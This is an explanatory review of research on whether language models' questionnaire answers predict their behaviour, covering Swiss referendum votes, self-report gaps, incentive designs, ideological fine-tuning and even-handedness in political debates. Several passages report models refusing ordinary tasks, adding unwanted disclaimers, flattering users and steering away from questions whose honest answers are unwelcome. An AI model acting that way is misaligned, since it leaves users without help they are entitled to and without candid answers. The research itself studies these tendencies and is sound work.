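A model's questionnaire score would be more useful if it predicted what the model does elsewhere. Since a model has no use for money, researchers have compared its questionnaire answers with its votes on real proposals, its advice to users, and its replies to people who argue about politics.

### A policy questionnaire and 48 referenda

In the most direct political test, *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) compared models' answers to Smartvote, a questionnaire Swiss voters use to find candidates who share their views, with the same models' votes on Swiss national referenda. One question is whether Switzerland should introduce a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month, and the possible answers are "yes", "rather yes", "rather no" and "no". Barmettler also compared the answers of 66 models with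 those of 184 members of the National Council, the larger chamber of the Swiss parliament.

Nine leading models then voted yes or no on 48 proposals that Swiss citizens had decided between March 2021 and March 2026. In the main version, each model read a short German summary from the official booklet that voters receive. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to vote 98% of the time, which left eight models. Barmettler compared their votes with the official recommendations of six parties, from the Social Democrats (SP) and the Greens on the left to the Swiss People's Party (SVP) on the right.

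| Eight models | Questionnaire | Referenda |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between how far right a party is and how much models agree with it | −0.77 | +0.34 |
| Agreement with the SP compared with the Centre party | 4 points higher | 22 points lower |

On the questionnaire, models mostly agreed more with parties further to the left. On the referenda, their agreement was 37 percentage points lower with the SP and 33 points lower with the Greens, but only 6 points lower with the centre-right FDP. Five of the eight models agreed most with the Centre party on the referenda.

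Barmettler also tested whether models further left on the questionnaire voted further left, measured by how much more often their votes matched the SP's recommendations than the SVP's. This measure's correlation with questionnaire position was −0.25 (p = 0.55), so the questionnaire didn't predict the votes. Barmettler concludes that the well-known left-wing lean depends on how it is measured, and that models facing real decisions behave like "cautious civil servants".

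### Do the votes contradict the questionnaire?

The evidence that models shifted towards the centre on average is much stronger than the evidence that their answers fail to predict their individual votes. All eight models shifted in the same direction, which would happen less than 1% of the time if each were equally likely to go either way. The correlation of −0.25 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.8 to 0.55. With only eight models, it would have had to reach about 0.7 in either direction to be statistically significant.

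The 66 models also differed very little on the questionnaire. On the main left-right dimension, they varied less than members of the same party did in four of the six parties. Testing the questionnaire on them is a bit like testing whether self-placement predicts votes by surveying eight members of one party. A measure could fail that test and still easily distinguish the SP from the SVP. Some of the voting records were also unstable, which would weaken any correlation. Mistral's model approved 17% of the proposals in German and 82% in Romansh, though it refused to answer many of the Romansh ones.

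The answer formats differed too. Barmettler scored the four questionnaire answers as 100, 75, 25 and 0 and calculated agreement from the squared difference. If a model says "rather yes" and a party says "rather no", they differ by 50 points and count as 75% in agreement:

100 × (1 − 50² ÷ 100²) = 75

In a yes-or-no vote, the same two opinions would count as complete disagreement. This rescaling can explain part of the overall fall in agreement, but it is less likely to explain why agreement fell so much more for the left than for the centre. Barmettler argues that it can't reverse the order of the parties. In principle it could, but probably not to this extent.

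Barmettler favours the explanation that the questionnaire covers principles while referenda concern specific laws with trade-offs. However, the questionnaire's proposal for a minimum wage of 4,000 francs is quite specific. The questionnaire prompts also included arguments for and against each proposal, while the referendum summaries didn't. When models read the full booklet with both sides' arguments, few of their votes changed.

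Grok approved only 3 of the 48 proposals and Mistral only 8, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. Left-wing parties recommend change more often than other parties do, so a model that nearly always votes no will seldom agree with them, whatever its politics. But the other six models approved between 45% and 65% of the proposals, so a habit of voting no can't explain much of their shift.

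Memorised results are a more serious problem, because most of the votes were probably in the news before the models' training ended. GPT-5.4 matched the Swiss majority on 47 of the 48 proposals, and another model matched it on 46. A model that differs from the voters on only one proposal must agree with each party almost exactly as often as the voters do, and centre parties tend to be on the winning side in Switzerland. Memorised results could therefore explain GPT-5.4's shift towards the centre, although Barmettler argues that they couldn't, since knowing who won doesn't determine which party a model agrees with.

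To check for memorisation, Barmettler looked at votes held after a model's release. Command A matched the majority on 75% of these votes and 80% of earlier ones, while Llama matched it on 62.5% and 75%. Each later figure is based on only eight votes, so one vote changes it by 12.5 percentage points. Even fewer votes have been held since the release of newer models such as GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 may also have judged the proposals much as the average Swiss voter would, rather than remembering the results, in which case it really was centrist.

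Finally, no law depended on the models' votes, and nobody gained or lost money from them. For the models, the referenda were therefore a second questionnaire with different questions, although Barmettler calls them a measure of political behaviour. The study tests convergent validity, and it gives a good reason not to treat a model's answers to a single questionnaire as its general political position. Putting the same 48 proposals to models in both formats would show how much of the shift comes from the format and how much from the choice of proposals.

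### Self-reports outside politics

Several larger studies have compared models' descriptions of themselves with their behaviour. None measured ideology, but they test how well a model's questionnaire answers predict its behaviour in general.

Earlier work of this kind used personality tests written for people, which is one objection to it. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 questions about habits typical of chatbots, such as adding unwanted disclaimers or refusing harmless requests. Each of 25 models answered every question 30 times. The answers formed five stable traits, including guardedness (how cautious a model is) and verbosity. Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary requests and had 151 people rate a sample of them for the same traits.

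The models' descriptions of themselves correlated only weakly with the human ratings, at 0.09 on average (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18). The ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations of 0.55 to 0.78, so noise in them can't explain such a low figure. For guardedness, the trait that people rated most consistently, the correlation was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it as slightly more guarded than average.

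Verbosity was a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40, although with 25 models even that could be due to chance. Models that called themselves verbose didn't write noticeably more words. People may have been responding to preambles and unrequested offers of help, which are closer than word count to what the questions were about.

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, found a much stronger connection under favourable conditions. They asked 11 models about their intentions and attitudes towards a specific behaviour, then tested that behaviour in the same conversation. Before a card game, for example, a model might rate the statement "I intend to flip cards carefully". The other tasks measured a model's sycophancy, honesty about its confidence, and implicit bias in associating words with social groups.

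| Task | Correlation in the same conversation | In separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

The average correlation for the first three tasks in the same conversation was 0.40, about as high as in research on people's intentions. Including the implicit bias task lowered the average to 0.25, because models that expressed a stronger intention to be unbiased gave more stereotyped answers. Kocielnik and colleagues had expected a mismatch on that task, since people's stated intentions also predict implicit bias poorly. Models' answers to questions about the Big Five, a standard set of broad personality traits, barely predicted their behaviour on any task.

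Kocielnik and colleagues calculated these correlations within each model, across 54 combinations of settings and instructions. A positive correlation means that when a model's answers indicate more risk-taking than usual, its choices tend to be riskier too. It doesn't show whether the models with the most cautious answers also make the most cautious choices, which someone choosing between models would want to know. Contreras's study compared models with each other and mostly did not find that pattern.

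The last column is the fairer test of prediction, because in a shared conversation a model can read its earlier answers and act consistently with them. Starting a new conversation prevents this, much as the delay between survey and experiment did in Groningen, and it eliminated the correlation for sycophancy. Kocielnik and colleagues found that the models described themselves similarly in both settings but behaved differently, which suggests that answering the questions had changed their behaviour. Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive correlation across conversations.

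Giving advice is closer to how people use chatbots. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) turned statements from psychological questionnaires into more than 2,000 everyday dilemmas and asked 25 models for recommendations. In one, a user who hasn't checked her savings has five minutes left to book a discounted trip to Iceland. All the models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, but in dilemmas where people disagreed about what to do, most models recommended the impulsive option more than half the time.

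The midpoint of a rating scale isn't equivalent to a 50% share of recommendations, so this comparison alone doesn't prove an inconsistency. A more telling result is that models' self-ratings often failed to predict which models would give more impulsive advice.

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) points to a possible reason for the gap. The researchers ranked ten values, such as security and power, by how strongly eight models endorsed them in questionnaires, and again by how likely each model was to express them in replies to real user queries. Rankings from two versions of a questionnaire correlated at 0.74, but the questionnaire rankings correlated with the reply rankings at only about 0.3.

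Models could often tell what a questionnaire item was meant to measure, but they were much worse at this with the user queries. When the researchers reworded items to hide their purpose, models became less consistent across items about the same value. Their consistency therefore comes partly from recognising the topic and giving an acceptable answer. Song and colleagues also had data from people who took the questionnaires and said which replies resembled their own thinking. These people's questionnaire answers did predict which replies they chose, so the two methods are related in people.

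Political questionnaires probably have the same weakness, since a statement about taxing the rich is obviously political. But these results may not carry over fully. Models may have firmer habits when they discuss taxes than when they describe their own caution, and they answer political questions by giving opinions about the world rather than describing themselves.

The size of the gap also depends on which answers researchers allow. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compares the values that models endorse in the abstract with their choices in specific scenarios. When models could give a neutral answer to the abstract questions, their answers matched their forced choices in scenarios substantially better, because this removed comparisons on which they had no clear preference. When they could also stay neutral in the scenarios, many kept answering "depends", and the correlation fell to about zero or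 below. A low correlation can therefore reflect neutral answers rather than choices that contradict a model's stated values.

### What could replace payment

A researcher can tell a model that it has $10, but the model can't spend the money, so it gives up nothing by being generous.

In *Benevolent Dictators?* by Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), eight models played the dictator game with imaginary money. Most of the models usually split it equally, whereas people give away about 28% on average. Some models gave more when they received the long system prompts of commercial chatbots, the standing instructions a company places before a user's message. Gemini gave away much more when the researchers called the currency "BTC" than when they called it "Bitcoin".

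An equal split by a model is therefore weak evidence of generosity, and even weaker evidence of political views. The model may habitually give the answer that sounds fair, as a person with nothing to lose might. Its sensitivity to names is a further problem, because views on sharing should not depend on an abbreviation.

In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) tested whether describing consequences changes models' choices. Nine models chose between a guaranteed number of tokens and a 50% chance of 20 tokens. The researchers varied the guaranteed amount from 5 to 15 to find where each model switched from the gamble to the guaranteed tokens. A model that chooses by average payoff alone would switch at about 10 tokens, and a cautious one would switch at a lower amount.

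At first the tokens had no meaning. In later versions, the prompt said that they would determine how many extra processor cores an AI received, how strongly developers steered its future answers towards helpfulness, or how much money a person got, at $10 a token. Eight of the nine models, all but GPT-5.6, reacted to at least one of these consequences. Of the 20 changes that were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, 18 were towards caution. Gemini 3.8 Flash reacted only when a person's money was at stake, switching 0.67 tokens earlier.

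People also tend to become more cautious when the stakes are real. But Mikaelson and colleagues didn't deliver the consequences or try to convince the models that they would, and they take no position on whether models treat such stakes as real. A model could have learned from human writing that people are careful with other people's money and be imitating them without having anything at stake itself.

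Delivering the rewards wouldn't necessarily have helped, because in a single exchange a model has only the text it is given. If one researcher writes "a person will receive $10 for each token" and pays, and another writes the same sentence and doesn't, the model will respond in the same way to both, apart from random variation. People also depend on the experimenter's word, but they may know the laboratory's reputation or have been paid there before. To respond to real stakes, a model would need some evidence of them, such as records of earlier payments or access to the account.

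The incentive doesn't have to benefit the model. In the baseline round in Groningen, choices affected only the receivers' pay. A researcher could likewise let a model choose between equal and efficient payments for three real people and then pay them accordingly. This would be an incentivised choice by the ordinary definition, but it would test the model's behaviour no better than an unpaid version with the same wording, unless the model could tell the two apart.

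Researchers can instead have a model choose between two tasks and then do the one it picked, as Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) did with 20 models in *AI Revealed Preferences*. In one experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as sorting a list alphabetically or writing metaphors. Most models chose the shorter version more often when the work was tedious than when it was creative, and this difference was larger in more capable models.

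Another experiment let models choose which of two questions to answer. They strongly avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. The effect was 310 points on the Elo rating scale, so a model choosing between two otherwise identical questions would avoid the one with the unwelcome answer about 86% of the time. Models also tended to avoid questions that called for an ethical judgement.

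Wang and colleagues compare their design to the incentives economists use, with the work itself replacing money. This clearly improves on asking models what they would prefer, because the choice determines what happens next. It's less clear whether the work is a burden to the model. A person who sorts 160 words gets bored and loses time, while a model produces more text. The researchers avoid this issue by defining a preference as a stable tendency to choose one thing over another. That definition is enough for predicting behaviour, but a preference in this sense doesn't show that a model will give something up for what it chooses.

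Some evidence suggests that language models' answers don't predict their choices. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Zhou and Ackerman tried to get models to work harder by offering them outcomes the models had said they preferred. The offers had no reliable effect on performance, which should have improved if the outcomes had worked as incentives.

A political version of the task experiment would be easy to run. Researchers could let a model choose between writing a speech for higher taxes and one for lower taxes, have it write the speech it chose, and test whether its questionnaire score predicted the choice. The result would need careful interpretation, because a model might choose a speech because it had seen more good examples of that kind.

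### Abstract games and realistic decisions

Realistic tasks may be more useful than symbolic stakes because they resemble the work people give to models. Mikaelson and colleagues therefore also tested the models in detailed scenarios. In one, the model manages a teachers' pension fund and chooses between an investment with a guaranteed return and one that might return 12% or 2% a year. In another, it acts as an AI system that chooses how many of its decisions it may make without human review.

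Claude Opus 5 was only mildly cautious with tokens it received for itself, but strongly cautious in six of the scenarios. The reason it gave for its pension fund choice was that retirees couldn't recover from a shortfall. In the scenario about human review, its reason was that it shouldn't try to maximise independence. Most other models usually calculated and chose the option with the higher average outcome, whatever the subject.

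GPT-5.6 is the clearest example of a model whose repeatable answers in one task didn't predict its choices in others. In the token game, it switched at the risk-neutral point almost every time, even when the researchers reworded or reordered the options. But it became more cautious as dollar amounts rose to $10 million, and it was strongly cautious about the pension fund. Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models give stable answers in simple games because they do the arithmetic. If so, users can infer little from that stability about what a model will do when a problem involves more than arithmetic.

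A language model might choose payments of 9, 5 and 3 over 5, 5 and 5 because it adds up the numbers and picks the larger total, then recommend a more equal split when someone asks how to divide an inheritance. Neither answer would clearly show the model's real view of equality, but the advice about the inheritance would matter more to the person who asked.

Even these scenarios aren't real deployments, since the model isn't actually managing a pension fund, and it may recognise the situation as a test. In Wang and colleagues' third experiment, models chose between realistic assignments from different industries and then started work. They preferred scientific and technical work to real estate. This is closer to ordinary use, although users normally assign a task rather than offer a choice of two.

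### Training that changes answers and behaviour together

Other evidence suggests that questionnaires do measure something broader. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions, one version with answers that favoured free markets and another with answers that favoured government intervention. The answers were in dry academic prose and didn't mention parties or politicians.

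Both versions' answers also changed on subjects that weren't in the training material, such as criminal justice and the environment. Another model rated their open-ended answers from 0 (right) to 1 (left). Averaged across topics, the ratings moved 0.19 to the right after right-wing training and 0.17 to the left after left-wing training. The same pattern appeared when the models chose between two fixed answers, which needed no rating. Scores on OpinionsQA, a test based on American opinion polls, also moved in the expected directions, falling from 0.05 to 0.01 after right-wing training and rising from 0.05 to 0.07 after left-wing training.

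This is better evidence than a change in a questionnaire score alone, because Kamal and colleagues found that training on neutral text can also change the score. Here, opposite training had opposite effects on three kinds of output, while answers to harmless questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely changed. Training on 62 practical business questions with a market-friendly slant, which resembled material a company might use, still produced about three-quarters of the original shift to the right.

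The training may partly have strengthened associations between words, because it also changed choices that political views can't explain. When asked which way to turn at a fork in the road, the right-trained models became more likely to choose "right" over "left", and the left-trained models less likely. Across several such pairs of directions, including clockwise and anticlockwise, the share of "right-wing" choices was 47% before training, about 54% after right-wing training and about 41% after left-wing training.

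The results are compatible with the weak correlations between models' self-reports and behaviour, because a large change in a model's training can move its questionnaire answers and its free answers together, while small differences between the scores of two commercial models predict nothing. A questionnaire may therefore be more useful for checking whether an update has changed a model's politics than for ranking models from different companies. But the OpinionsQA scores changed by only a few hundredths, so a developer would need to know how much they vary between runs.

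### Even-handedness in ordinary use

Most people who use a chatbot ask it to explain a policy, improve an argument or say who is right, rather than to fill in a questionnaire. An evaluation of even-handedness compares how a model treats similar requests from different political sides. For example, it might compare the quality of an essay for stricter immigration rules with that of an essay for looser ones, or how often the model refuses to write each.

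Treating both political sides equally is a different property from ideology. A model could give left-wing answers to every questionnaire and still write equally good essays for both sides. Another might refuse to state any opinion, and so have no ideology score, but be more willing to help one side. Similarly, an employer might care less about how a civil servant votes than about whether she treats all applicants the same way.

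*User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models respond more favourably to arguments from one side. Four open models from the Qwen and Llama families debated for five turns with simulated users whose outlooks ranged from radical left to radical right. Other models then judged whether each reply accepted the user's argument, built on it, qualified it or challenged it.

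The most informative version separated users' outlooks from the positions they defended by having users of every outlook argue both for and against each statement in the Political Compass Test. For example, a left-wing user might oppose a tax increase because it burdens workers, and a right-wing user might oppose it as government overreach. The table shows how often models accepted or built on the argument in the final turn.

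| User's outlook | Defending a progressive position | Defending a conservative position |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 80.1% | 37.0% |
| Radical right | 45.9% | 10.8% |

The difference between the columns shows which positions models favour, which is close to what a questionnaire measures. The rows show how evenly models treat left-wing and right-wing users. When both users defended a conservative position, models were more than three times as likely to accept the left-wing user's argument as the right-wing user's. The gap between ordinary left-wing and right-wing users was smaller, at 13.6 percentage points after adjustment for the position and other characteristics.

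The researchers found the same pattern when they rebuilt 5,376 debates from Debate.org, a website where people argued over political and other questions. After adjustment, models were 7.6 points more likely to accept arguments from left-wing participants than from right-wing ones. This also happened when two opposing users were in the same conversation, so the pattern can't come only from models agreeing with whoever is speaking.

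This can be reconciled with Törnberg and Schimmel's finding that models move much further towards a conservative asker than towards a progressive one, since a model can accommodate everyone to some extent and still accommodate one side more. Models in the debates did move towards right-wing users. In a version where users chose their own positions, models accepted 8.8% of radical right users' arguments in the first turn and 18.6% in the fifth, while the share for left-wing users rose from 48.2% to 81.9%. The models and the tasks also differed, since changing a multiple-choice answer isn't the same as accepting an argument.

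A gap between users isn't necessarily unfair, because their arguments differed. Another language model wrote the arguments and may have written better ones for the left. Human checkers looked for similar quality, but a stronger test would have people of different political views rate how convincing each argument was. Arguments from the radical right may also appeal to values that many people outside it reject. Anyone who evaluates even-handedness has to decide which arguments deserve equal treatment, and the comparison between ordinary left and right is easier to defend than the comparison with the extremes.

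Training can change this behaviour too. Elbouanani and colleagues fine-tuned two of the models on political articles from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia whose political content leans further right. The smaller model was 13.1 points more likely to accept arguments from left-wing users than from right-wing ones after training on Wikipedia, and 1.2 points less likely after training on Grokipedia. In the larger model, the gap was 8.6 points with Wikipedia and almost zero with Grokipedia. Giving the retrained models a political questionnaire would show whether their own answers had also shifted.
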